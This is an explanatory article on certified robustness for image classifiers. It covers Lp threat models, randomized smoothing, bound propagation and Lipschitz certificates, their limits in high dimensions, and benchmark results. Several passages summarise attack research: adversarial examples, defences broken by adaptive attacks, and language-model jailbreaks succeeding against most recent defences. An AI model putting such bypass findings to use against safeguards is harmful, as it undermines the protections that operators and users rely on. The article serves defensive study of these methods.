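# Certified robustness radii compared with the perturbations real attackers use

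## What a robustness certificate guarantees and what attackers change

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a machine-learning model gives the same output for every input within a stated distance of a given one. Researchers have developed such proofs mainly for image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into fixed classes. The distance is usually small, equivalent to a slight change in pixel brightness. Within that distance, the proof holds against every attack, including ones not yet invented. It does not cover larger changes or other kinds of change, and attackers of deployed systems can make both. How much a certificate protects in practice therefore depends on how many real attacks fall within the certified distance.

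### Adversarial examples and threat models

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) brought the problem that certificates address to wide notice in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a neural network classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would produce a different label of their choosing. They found such a change for every image and network they studied, and people could hardly see it. In one set of pictures, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered image an ostrich. Random noise did much less damage. On handwritten digits, the classifier was still right 51% of the time under noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable, but it was never right after deliberate changes about one-sixteenth as large.

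They named these inputs adversarial examples. The term now covers any input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers a simple explanation of why such small changes are enough. An image has many thousands of pixel values. If an attacker changes each one slightly in the direction that favours the wrong answer, the small effects add up to a large change in the model's score, whereas the effects of random changes mostly cancel out.

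Whether a model is "secure" against such inputs depends on the attacker, so any claim of security needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The attacker may want any error at all or a particular one, such as a malicious program that passes as harmless. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows the model and the defence completely, a long-standing rule in cryptography. The threat model must limit what the attacker can change, since an attacker who can rewrite the model's weights or replace the whole picture will always win. Carlini and colleagues also want the threat model written down because it makes a claim of robustness falsifiable.

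### Measuring a change

Most threat models in this research limit the size of the change in an Lp norm, a measure of how far apart two lists of numbers are. For example, an attacker might take a grey image of four pixels, each with brightness 100 on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), then raise the first pixel by 3 and lower the third by 4. The L0 size of this change is 2, because two pixels differ. Its L-infinity size is 4, the largest change to any single pixel. Its L2 size is the straight-line distance, √(3² + 4²) = 5.

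An Lp ball is the set of all inputs within a given Lp distance of one input. For an image of two pixels, the L2 ball is a circle and the L-infinity ball is a square; for larger images, they are the higher-dimensional equivalents. Papers often rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1, which makes their radii hard to picture. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), an L2 radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel value by the full 255 levels, 100 values by 25 levels each, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each. The same radius allows a change of less than one level per value if the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a colour image 224 pixels square.

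Suppose a classifier takes the four-pixel image and computes 3 times the first pixel, minus 4 times the third, plus 80. It answers "cat" if the result is negative and "dog" if it is positive. The original image scores −20, so the answer is "cat". For a linear classifier like this one, the L2 distance from the image to the boundary between "cat" and "dog" is the size of the score divided by the L2 length of the weights, here 20/5 = 4. This proves that no change of L2 size below 4 can turn the answer into "dog". The attacker's change has size 5 and raises the score to +5, so the answer becomes "dog".

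The example also shows that the proof guarantees nothing outside the ball. Brightening all four pixels by 50 lowers the score to −70, still "cat", but darkening them by 50 raises it to +30, "dog". A person would see the same picture in better or worse light. Both versions are at an L2 distance of 100 from the original, twenty-five times the certified radius, so the certificate covers neither.

### What the certificate states

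Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, write the certified property as follows. A classifier F is ε-locally robust at an input x if, for every input x′,

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε implies F(x′) = F(x),

where the bars stand for the chosen Lp norm. A certified radius is a value of ε for which someone has proved this. The word "local" matters, because the statement concerns one x and says nothing of the next image. The definition also leaves out the true label. If the four-pixel image really showed a dog, the answer "cat" would be wrong and its certified radius would still be 4.

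Neural networks have no formula as short as the linear one, so researchers rely on certifiers, which take a model, an input and a radius and return yes or no. A certifier is sound if the model is locally robust at every input it certifies, and this property is what makes a yes a certificate. It is complete if every no means that an adversarial example exists inside the ball. Li, Xie and Li (2020) note in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that complete verification is NP-complete, which in practice means that the running time can grow very quickly with the size of the network. Certifiers for large networks are therefore incomplete, and when one returns no for an image, either the image is vulnerable or the method was too weak to prove it safe. Some are also sound only with high probability. Cohen and colleagues, whose method relies on random sampling, accept a 0.1% chance that a radius it returns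 is wrong.

A certificate covers one input, so researchers summarise a model by its certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which it also has a certificate at a given radius ε. If a model gets 800 of 1,000 test images right and the certifier succeeds on 600 of those 800, certified accuracy at that radius is 60%. Certificates on the 200 misclassified images are not counted. Mangal and colleagues prove that no attacker who stays within ε can push the model's expected accuracy below its certified accuracy, provided that inputs with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart and that a change within ε never alters the true label. Running known attacks against a model gives an upper bound on its accuracy under attack, which a new attack may lower.

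### Why small balls, and why proofs

The choice of small balls goes back to the first paper, in which Szegedy and colleagues assumed that a change too small to see does not normally change what a picture shows, so a good classifier should ignore it. Goodfellow and colleagues added that a classifier has no reason to react to differences smaller than the sensor or file format preserves. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range. Their best-known demonstration changed a network's answer with an L-infinity perturbation of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

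From there the small ball became a stand-in for "changes people cannot see", which nobody knows how to define exactly. The ball is a precise set with a simple shape, so researchers can prove statements about every point in it. No comparable description exists for "all pictures that mean the same to a person". Researchers could train a second model to decide whether two images mean the same, but Mangal and colleagues point out that an attacker could then fool both models at once, and the proof would depend on an unreliable model. Researchers have disputed the small ball's value as a model of real threats from early on. Carlini and colleagues call it highly limited but still find it a useful exercise.

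The demand for proofs came instead from a series of failed defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference that claimed, without proof, to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Attack programs usually follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's error fastest. Seven of the nine defences worked by making that gradient useless, on purpose or by accident, so the programs failed to find adversarial examples that still existed. Using substitutes for the gradient, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these defences completely and one partially, within the limits set in each defence's own paper.

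Defences continued to fail even when their inventors had tested them with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with the particular defence in mind. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) bypassed 13 published defences that had been tested this way. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) bypassed 12 recent defences for language models. Its attacks succeeded in more than 90% of attempts against most of them, although the original evaluations of the majority had found success rates near zero.

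Because one working attack refutes a defence, the defender has to show that no attack can work, and failed attacks can't show that, however many there are. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) presented their certificate as a way out of this "arms race" between attackers and defenders. They trained a small network to read handwritten digits and proved that no attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could raise its error on the test set above 35%. Without any attack, the error was 4.2%. Some of the images that account for the difference may have been safe, but the method could not prove it.

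### What else attackers change

A robustness certificate proves that no perturbation inside a given ball changes the model's prediction, but real attackers can make changes that fall outside the ball. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined plausible attacks on real systems and asked what limits each attacker faces. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright check while keeping the picture watchable. Viewers tolerate visible changes, so pirates crop the image or film a television screen. A spammer needs an image that carries the advertisement, and a thief with a stolen phone can show the face-recognition camera anything at all. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a convincing case in which the attacker's altered input had to be indistinguishable from the original, and they found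 none.

Four types of change recur in research on attacks outside the ball. One is geometric transformation, which rotates, shifts or rescales an image. This is the standard example of a semantic attack, which may be large in an Lp norm but does not change the meaning for a person. For example, shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible but changes almost every pixel value, so it is a large change in any Lp norm.

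A patch attack changes only one small region of an image or one object in a scene, but it can change that area by any amount. Examples include stickers that make a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign and printed spectacle frames that cause errors in face recognition.

Paraphrasing a text, like rotating an image, can change a classifier's output without changing what the input means to a person. For example, an attacker can swap words for synonyms or rewrite a sentence so that the classifier changes a review's label from positive to negative.

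A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce output it was trained to refuse. The attacker can write anything, from a role-play scenario to a string of gibberish, at any length.

### Four conditions for coverage

Coverage is the share of attacks in a stated collection that a certificate proves harmless. It can be used to compare certificates with the changes attackers make. A certificate covers an attack only if four conditions all hold.

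1. Starting point: the attack begins from an identifiable original input.
2. Radius: the change is of the kind that the certificate concerns, and its size is within the certified radius.
3. Certified original: the model has a certificate for that original input and handles it correctly.
4. Harm: the property that the certificate guarantees is the one whose failure does the damage.

A certified ball is centred on a starting input. Laboratory attacks always have one, because the researcher picks an image from a test set and alters it, but much real abuse does not. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce an example of image spam that its maker composed from scratch to get past a filter. Jailbreaks raise the same difficulty. One can always pick some harmless or refused prompt and measure the distance from there, but the attacker need not have started with it.

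Most semantic attacks on a model whose certificate is in an Lp norm do not meet the radius condition, but this does not make the certificate false. If a defence claims robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack of L2 size 3 is useful to know about but does not break the claim, by the rule that Carlini and colleagues set out. Certificates can also cover changes that are not defined pixel by pixel. For instance, researchers have certified ranges of rotation angle, and a rotation within the certified range would meet the condition.

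A deployed system complicates the third condition because it receives only the input that arrives, not the original. It can compute a certificate for that input, but Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that such a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different label. It does not show that the current label is right or that nobody has tampered with the input. An adversarial example well inside the wrong class can also have a certificate. Their limiting case is a useless classifier that gives every input the same label and so gets a certificate for each one.

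A robustness certificate does not rule out harm. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can spend weeks designing a subtle sticker or can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. A proof about how the classifier labels slightly altered pictures of the standing sign does not cover the second attack. The gap between what is certified and what prevents harm is wider for language models. Whether an image classifier's output is an error depends on the input, since "cat" is wrong only if the picture does not show a cat. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position* that a harmful answer to a jailbreak is harmful whatever the prompt was. A guarantee that two similar prompts get the same answer therefore does not establish safety unless someone has also shown that the answer is harmless.

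Because all four conditions must hold, coverage can be no higher than the share of attacks that meet the most demanding one. Coverage also depends heavily on which attacks are in the collection. Suppose the collection has one attack on each image in a test set, each attack is an Lp change within radius r, and the harm in question is a wrong label. Three of the conditions then hold by construction, and coverage equals certified accuracy at r. The same model with the same certificates has zero coverage on a collection of image spam made from scratch.

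## How a certified radius is proved

For the four-pixel classifier, a single division gave the certified radius because the score was one linear formula. A neural network has a bend at every neuron, and often has millions of neurons, so researchers prove a radius that may be smaller than the true one. Randomized smoothing uses a vote over noisy copies of the input, bound propagation uses the range of values each neuron can take, and Lipschitz certification uses a limit on how fast the network's scores can change.

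### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f, the base classifier, into a new classifier g. To get g's answer for an image, one adds random noise to every pixel value, runs f on the result, repeats this with fresh noise and takes the most frequent label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Cohen and colleagues proved that g's answer stays the same under every change of L2 size below

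R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here p₁ is a lower bound on the probability that f gives the most frequent label under noise, and p₂ is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

Suppose there are two classes, σ is 0.5, and f answers "cat" on at least 99% of the noisy copies. Then "dog" gets at most 1%. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.326, so the radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. With two classes, the formula simplifies to σ × Φ⁻¹(p₁).

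The proof uses the base classifier that would be easiest to attack. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and the defender knows only that f answers "cat" on 99% of the cloud. An attacker who changes the image moves the centre of the cloud. The "cat" share falls fastest if the other 1% all lies straight ahead, behind a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. A boundary that cuts 1% off a normal distribution lies 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, which is 1.16 when σ is 0.5. In this worst case, a move of 0.5 lowers the "cat" share from 99% to about 91%, 1.0 lowers it to 63%, and 1.16 lowers it to 50%, where the answer can flip. For any other base classifier with the same vote, the attacker must move at least as far to flip the answer.

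This argument doesn't depend on how f works inside, so smoothing applies to networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues also showed that the formula is tight, meaning that for every change larger than R, there is some base classifier with the same vote at the original image for which the change alters g's answer. Proving a larger radius would therefore require more information about f than the vote provides.

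In practice nobody knows the exact probabilities, so the certifier estimates them in four steps:

1. It runs 100 noisy copies through f and takes the most frequent label as its guess.
2. It runs 100,000 fresh copies and counts the votes for that label.
3. It computes a lower confidence bound p₁ that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high, and sets p₂ to 1 − p₁.
4. It returns the radius if p₁ is above one half, and otherwise abstains.

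To reach a bound of 0.99, a label needs about 99,100 of the 100,000 votes.

Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius. A label with true probability p wins all n votes with probability pⁿ, so a unanimous vote rules out only values of p for which pⁿ is below 0.001. The lower bound on p is therefore 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 votes it is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 1.91 when σ is 0.5. This cap applies even if f answers "cat" for every possible image, in which case the true radius is infinite. A thousand unanimous votes give a radius of 1.23 and a million give 2.17, and each tenfold increase in votes adds less than the one before. Because of the cap, graphs of certified accuracy for smoothed classifiers fall gradually as the radius grows and then drop to zero at one point.

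More noise raises the cap on the radius in proportion, but it also obscures more of the image. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images for this reason, and still found that a larger σ gave larger radii but fewer correct answers.

Certification is slow. Certifying one image from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, took 110 seconds on the graphics card that Cohen and colleagues used. At that rate, the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set would take about two months, and Mangal and colleagues note that researchers usually certify about 1% of them. An answer without a certificate needs far fewer copies, and took 0.15 seconds with 100. However, an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can still push the vote close to even, which makes this quick procedure abstain instead of giving the right label.

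### Bound propagation

Bound propagation works on the network itself, without added noise. It starts from the set of inputs an attacker can reach and computes limits on the network's outputs layer by layer.

A network with two neurons is enough to show the method. Let x be the amount by which an attacker changes one pixel, so that x = 0 is the original image. The neurons compute

h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 4).

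The function max(0, ·) is called ReLU and is one of the most common nonlinear functions in neural networks. The network's score is 24 − 4h₁ + 3h₂, and it classifies the input as "cat" as long as the score is positive. The score is 24 at x = 0 and falls as x rises, reaching 0 at x = 12, so the true radius is 12. The task is to prove a radius of 10.

The simplest version, interval bound propagation, keeps a lowest and a highest value for each quantity:

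- x lies between −10 and 10.
- h₁ lies between 0 and 10.
- x − 4 lies between −14 and 6, so h₂ lies between 0 and 6.
- The score lies between 24 − 40 + 0 = −16 and 24 − 0 + 18 = 42.

Because the lower limit is negative, the certifier cannot exclude "dog" and returns "no", although the actual score stays between 2 and 24. The bounds loosen at the last step, where the lower limit of −16 combines h₁ = 10, which happens only at x = 10, with h₂ = 0, which happens only when x is at most 4. Intervals record the range of each neuron but not that both neurons depend on the same x. In a deep network, the extra width passes into the next layer and can grow there.

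Linear relaxation keeps that dependence by bounding each neuron with straight lines in x. The line through the two end points of h₁ lies on or above it, so h₁ ≤ (x + 10)/2. Below h₂ one can draw any line that passes through its bend with a slope between 0 and 1. With slope 2/3, h₂ ≥ (2/3)(x − 4). Substituting both into the score gives

score ≥ 24 − 2(x + 10) + 2(x − 4) = −4.

The terms in x cancel, and the lower limit improves from −16 to −4. A limit of −4 still does not prove the radius, and no other choice of line would prove it. At x = 4 the upper line allows h₁ to be 7, but the neuron's real output there is 4.

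Branch-and-bound removes the slack by splitting the problem at a neuron's bend and bounding each part separately. If x is at most 0, both neurons give 0 and the score is 24. If x is at least 0, then h₁ equals x exactly and h₂ is at least x − 4, so the score is at least 24 − 4x + 3(x − 4) = 12 − x, which is no lower than 2. The score is positive in both parts, so the answer is "cat" for every x from −10 to 10.

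Such a certifier tests one radius at a time, so finding the largest provable radius means trying several. For this network, intervals succeed for every radius below 6, linear relaxation for every radius below 8, and branch-and-bound for every radius below 12, which is the true robustness radius.

Real verifiers combine these steps. Each split adds a condition such as "neuron 1 is active", and ordinary bound propagation cannot make full use of such conditions, so earlier programs passed every branch to a slower general solver. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) instead builds the condition into the bound with an adjustable multiplier, β. The extra term is zero or negative inside the branch, so the lower bound stays valid there. The term is positive outside the branch, so inputs there no longer lower the bound. The method ran up to a thousand times faster than branch-and-bound with a linear-programming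 solver. It forms the core of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2021 VNN-COMP, a competition for neural-network verifiers. The α stands for the slopes of the lower lines, such as the 2/3 above, which the program also adjusts. Users can stop the program early and keep a valid but looser bound.

### Why exact verification is hard

Splitting at every bend eventually gives an exact answer, because the network is linear once each ReLU is fixed as active or inactive. But in the worst case, a network with n ReLUs requires solving 2ⁿ linear problems, according to *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). The paper studies the networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so the worst case is about 10⁹⁰ problems.

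*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) dealt with networks of this size by postponing the splits. Its solver first sets the ReLU conditions aside and works on the linear part of the problem. The limits it derives often show that a neuron can only be active, or only inactive, and each such neuron needs no split. The running time can still explode in the worst case, according to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021). *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a recent version for image networks, also lets a neuron's input and output disagree at first, repairs the mismatch later and splits only where it has to.

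The same team proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which suggests that cleverer programming will not remove the worst case. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that verifying a ReLU network is as hard as deciding whether the variables of a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. Checking one proposed adversarial example takes a single run of the network. A method that always quickly found one, or quickly proved that none exists, would also solve every such logical problem quickly, and no such method is known. Particular networks can be much easier to verify, but Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no exact method had gone beyond about 100,000 neurons, and that networks of that size needed a kind of training that limited what they could learn.

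Training can also make crude methods work, including interval bounds, which are usually weak on an ordinary network. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, trained networks to improve the interval bound itself. The bound became tight, and the networks reached higher verified accuracy than those trained with more elaborate methods. The proof then applies to a network trained to suit the certifier, rather than to one that somebody already has.

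### Lipschitz networks

The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the greatest factor by which it can magnify the distance between two inputs. If a network's constant is known, a certificate takes one subtraction and one division. The margin is the winning score minus the runner-up's score. Under a change of L2 size r, the list of scores moves by at most L × r, and the difference between two entries of that list moves by at most √2 times as much. The answer therefore cannot change within the radius

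R = margin / (L × √2).

For a network with a single score, like the two-neuron one, the factor √2 drops out and R is the size of the score divided by L. For example, the four-pixel classifier had a score of 20 and a constant of 5, so its radius was 4.

A large margin doesn't show that a network is robust unless one also knows how fast the margin can shrink. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one small photograph. ResNet-56, an ordinary image classifier with 56 layers, has a margin of 10.2, but an attack reduces it to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The margin thus falls by roughly 146 per unit of distance, so the constant must be above 100. A network designed to have a constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

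The constant of an ordinary network is hard to compute. Multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper limit that is easy to compute, but this limit quickly becomes too large to be useful as layers are added. If each of 56 layers could stretch distances by up to 20%, the product would be about 27,000, and a margin of 10.2 would certify a radius of less than 0.0003. The product also overstates the constant of the two-neuron network. Its first layer has constant √2 and its output layer has constant 5, so the product is 7.07 and the radius is 24/7.07, or 3.4. The score's steepest slope is actually 4, which would give a radius of 6.

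For this reason, designers build networks in which every layer has a constant of at most 1, so that the product is also at most 1. The constant of a layer of weights is the largest singular value of its matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input. Designers can divide the matrix by that value, or compute the weights from other numbers with a formula that always yields a length-preserving matrix. They can also add a penalty for stretching during training, but this only brings the constant close to 1 and doesn't guarantee that it is at most 1. Training must also reward large margins. Brau and colleagues warn that otherwise the certified radii are correct but close to zero.

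Smoothing imposes a Lipschitz bound whatever the base classifier, because applying Φ⁻¹ to the smoothed probability of a label gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. In the example with σ = 0.5, this bound is 2, and dividing the converted probability, 2.33, by 2 again gives 1.16.

The theorem is about real numbers, and the radius a program computes from it is reliable only if the code is correct. Brau and colleagues report that a check of one published Lipschitz certifier found exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that distance succeeded on an even larger share. Errors can also arise because a common way to estimate the largest singular value approaches it from below. If the calculation stops early, L is too small and the certified radius is too large.

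### The methods compared

| | Randomized smoothing | Bound propagation | Lipschitz networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Probabilistic, usually with a 0.1% chance of error | Deterministic | Deterministic |
| Cost of one certificate | About 100,000 runs of the network | From one pass with intervals to exponentially many branches | One ordinary run |
| Permitted models | Any classifier, preferably with training on noisy images | Small networks, or larger ones with training that tightens the bounds | Networks built from layers with a known constant |
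| Radius for the two-neuron network | About 11.8 with σ = 6 | 6 with intervals, 8 with linear relaxation, 12 with branch-and-bound | 3.4 from the layer constants, 6 from the exact constant |

The last row favours smoothing. The two-neuron network answers "cat" for every x below 12, so a single boundary separates the classes, which is the worst case for which the smoothing formula is tight. Sampling error reduces the smoothing radius only slightly. With σ = 1 instead of 6, all the votes would agree and the cap would limit the radius to 3.8. The row also puts intervals and Lipschitz constants at a disadvantage, because they perform best on networks trained with them in mind.

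For a deployed system, the choice depends mostly on the other rows. Cullen and colleagues point out that smoothing needs changes only before the model's input and after its output, and that the noisy copies can run in parallel. Bound propagation needs time and memory that grow with the model, and someone has to derive bounds for every type of layer. Lipschitz certificates can be at least ten times faster to compute than smoothing certificates, but their radii are often smaller. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* that smoothing is too slow for real-time use, whereas Lipschitz networks lose some accuracy on ordinary inputs and cannot use the standard pretrained models.

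The restriction on architecture matters especially for language models, which are built on transformers. A transformer's attention layers multiply the input by itself, so there is no fixed limit on how much they can magnify a change. Researchers have designed substitutes with a limit, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older type of image classifier.

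### How smoothing radii shrink with dimension

The smoothing certificate is in the L2 norm, while many attacks in the research literature have an L-infinity limit. If an attacker changes each of d values by ε, the L2 size of the change is ε√d, so an L2 radius of R guarantees an L-infinity radius of R/√d. For a colour image 32 pixels square, d is 3,072, and an L2 radius of 1.16 gives an L-infinity radius of 0.021, or about 5 of the 255 brightness levels. For an image 224 pixels square, d is 150,528, and the same L2 radius gives 0.003, less than one level.

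In 2020 three groups asked whether a different kind of noise could avoid this loss, and all three proved that it could not help much. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied noise drawn independently for each pixel value from the same symmetric distribution. They proved that the L-infinity radius is at most

(σ / (2√2 × √d)) × (1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂),

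where p₁ and p₂ are now the exact probabilities of the two leading labels. With σ = 0.5, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and an image 224 pixels square, the limit is 0.009, about 2.3 brightness levels. Normal noise already achieves a third of that.

In their proof, an attacker brightens every value by the same ε. The sum of all the values then rises by ε × d, while the noise in that sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d, because independent errors partly cancel. A base classifier that uses the sum will therefore detect the attack once ε is around σ/√d. The certificate has to hold for every base classifier with the observed vote, including this one, so the radius is limited to about σ/√d. For general Lp norms with p above 2, the same argument makes the radius shrink as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p). With uniform noise, the L-infinity limit shrinks faster, as 1/d.

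Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) show in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that, to keep the L-infinity radius from shrinking, the noise variance at 99% of the pixel values must grow in proportion to d. Since brightness has a fixed range, the noise eventually overwhelms the picture. They conclude that certifying in L2 and dividing by √d is close to the best that smoothing can do.

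*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) gives the broadest result. Its theorem covers any noise, including noise that differs from one input to the next, as long as smoothing does not make distant inputs indistinguishable. If the certifier uses only the label probabilities, the L-infinity radius can be at most of order 1/√d, where d is the input dimension, and the L1 and L2 radii cannot grow with d. Gaussian noise reaches these limits up to a constant factor.

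These theorems limit what smoothing can prove, but they do not show that a successful attack exists just beyond the provable radius on any particular network. They also do not rule out a larger σ. Cohen and colleagues had argued that higher-resolution images remain recognisable under more noise, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, and that a larger σ then gives a larger radius. In experiments so far, this has not been enough to stop L-infinity radii from shrinking as images get larger. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that L2 radii stay about the same from small images to large ones.

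*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) uses a bound from earlier work that, for normal noise, limits the L2 radius to about 5σ at any dimension. Although the bound contains the factor 5/√d, the rest of the expression is roughly the length of a typical noise vector, which is about σ√d for normal noise, so the √d terms cancel. This limit agrees with Cohen and colleagues' formula, since a radius near 5σ would already need an almost perfect vote.

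Li and colleagues collect more information than the vote, which is one of the options Yang and colleagues had left open. They sample a second noise distribution, often one restricted to shorter noise vectors, and this rules out many of the worst-case base classifiers. They prove that if f makes no errors on the shorter noise vectors, the L2 radius is at least 0.02 × σ × √d for high enough dimensions and a suitable type of noise. This bound grows with image size, which keeps the L-infinity radius constant at 0.02σ. When σ is 0.5, that is 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels.

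A finite sample can show that f errs very rarely, but not that it never errs. Li and colleagues found that this small remaining uncertainty quickly suppresses the growth. Their method still certified larger radii than standard smoothing on every dataset they tried, so the limit has eased somewhat in practice, as well as in theory under an assumption about f.

### Limits of convex relaxation

Linear relaxation also has a limit. In the two-neuron network, no choice of lines raised the lower bound above −4. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether real networks have the same problem. It brought the existing verifiers of this type into one framework and computed the best bound that any method within it could reach, which took more than 22 years of processor time. For networks that classify digits and small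 photographs, this bound was not much better than the bounds from fast approximate methods. A wide gap remained between the images that the verifiers could prove safe and the images on which attacks failed. Better optimisation could not close this gap, because the relaxation itself was loose. Unlike the theorems on smoothing, this is an experimental finding about particular networks.

Later work got past this barrier. The framework treats each ReLU as a function of one number, the weighted sum of its inputs. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) derives tighter limits for a single neuron, and its fast algorithm proved more than the strongest possible method within the old framework. Branch-and-bound also gets past the barrier, as when splitting raised the bound from −4 to 2, but the number of branches can grow exponentially. Gowal and colleagues avoided the problem by changing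 the network, training it to have tight bounds.

No comparable barrier is known for Lipschitz networks. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that certain networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate every single-output function with the same constant. Mangal and colleagues argue that accuracy and certified robustness need not conflict if the classes lie far enough apart. Zhang and colleagues describe a loss of ordinary accuracy in present networks, but better training may reduce it.

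### The attack set is an assumption

All three methods cover every attack inside the chosen set of changes, which for the two-neuron network was every x from −10 to 10.

The number 10, however, is an assumption. The interval calculation starts from it, the other methods compare their radius with it, and none of the methods involves checking what attackers do. For smoothing, the shape of the set is also fixed, because Cohen and colleagues proved that the changes one can certify from the vote under normal noise alone form exactly an L2 ball.

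The same assumption applies when Zhang and colleagues prove that a system will detect attacks, rather than that its answers will stay the same. A successful attack within distance ε of a correctly classified image cannot have a large margin, so the system refuses every input whose margin is small. If the Lipschitz constant is known, the system refuses every successful attack of L2 size up to ε, along with some harmless images. The defender chooses and announces ε, and Zhang and colleagues say they make no claim about attackers who exceed it.

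## How large certified radii are on benchmarks

The defender chooses the radius, but a certifier can prove fewer inputs safe as the radius grows. Researchers measure this trade-off as certified accuracy on standard image datasets. Interpreting that figure requires knowing the radius, the norm, the dataset and the model's clean accuracy, which is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly. The most common datasets are ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. By convention, radii measure changes in brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

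### Certified accuracy in the L2 norm

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best ImageNet results among Lipschitz networks. Its largest model, with two billion parameters, certifies 22.4% of test images at an L2 radius of 1, with a clean accuracy of 41.0%. At a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, a model of the same size certifies 41.2%, with a clean accuracy of 57.0%. The two models were trained separately because a Lipschitz network has to learn margins suited to a particular radius, and training for the larger radius lowered clean accuracy by 16 percentage points. The result at radius 1 is still a clear improvement on LiResNet, an earlier network that certified 14.2% with a clean accuracy of 18.8%.

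The gain came largely from using a larger network. Much of the training time for earlier designs went to keeping the weight matrices length-preserving, which LipNeXt does with less computation. On 400 ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth helped much less, and a 128-layer network did hardly better than a 32-layer one.

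On CIFAR-10, the best LipNeXt model has a clean accuracy of 92.7%. It certifies 81.7% of images at 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255 (about 0.42). Its training data included synthetic images from a generative model. Without these images, larger networks overfit the small training set, and a model with 256 million parameters certified 43.3% at 108/255, compared with 45.9% for a model a quarter of its size. Brau and colleagues cite an experiment on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training data added about 5% to certified accuracy.

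Randomized smoothing reaches much higher figures on ImageNet. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) put a denoiser in front of a pretrained classifier to clean up the noisy copies, then trained the classifier on cases where the denoiser badly misjudges the noise. The system certifies 64% of images at an L2 radius of 1 (79% clean accuracy) and 29% at a radius of 3 (68% clean accuracy).

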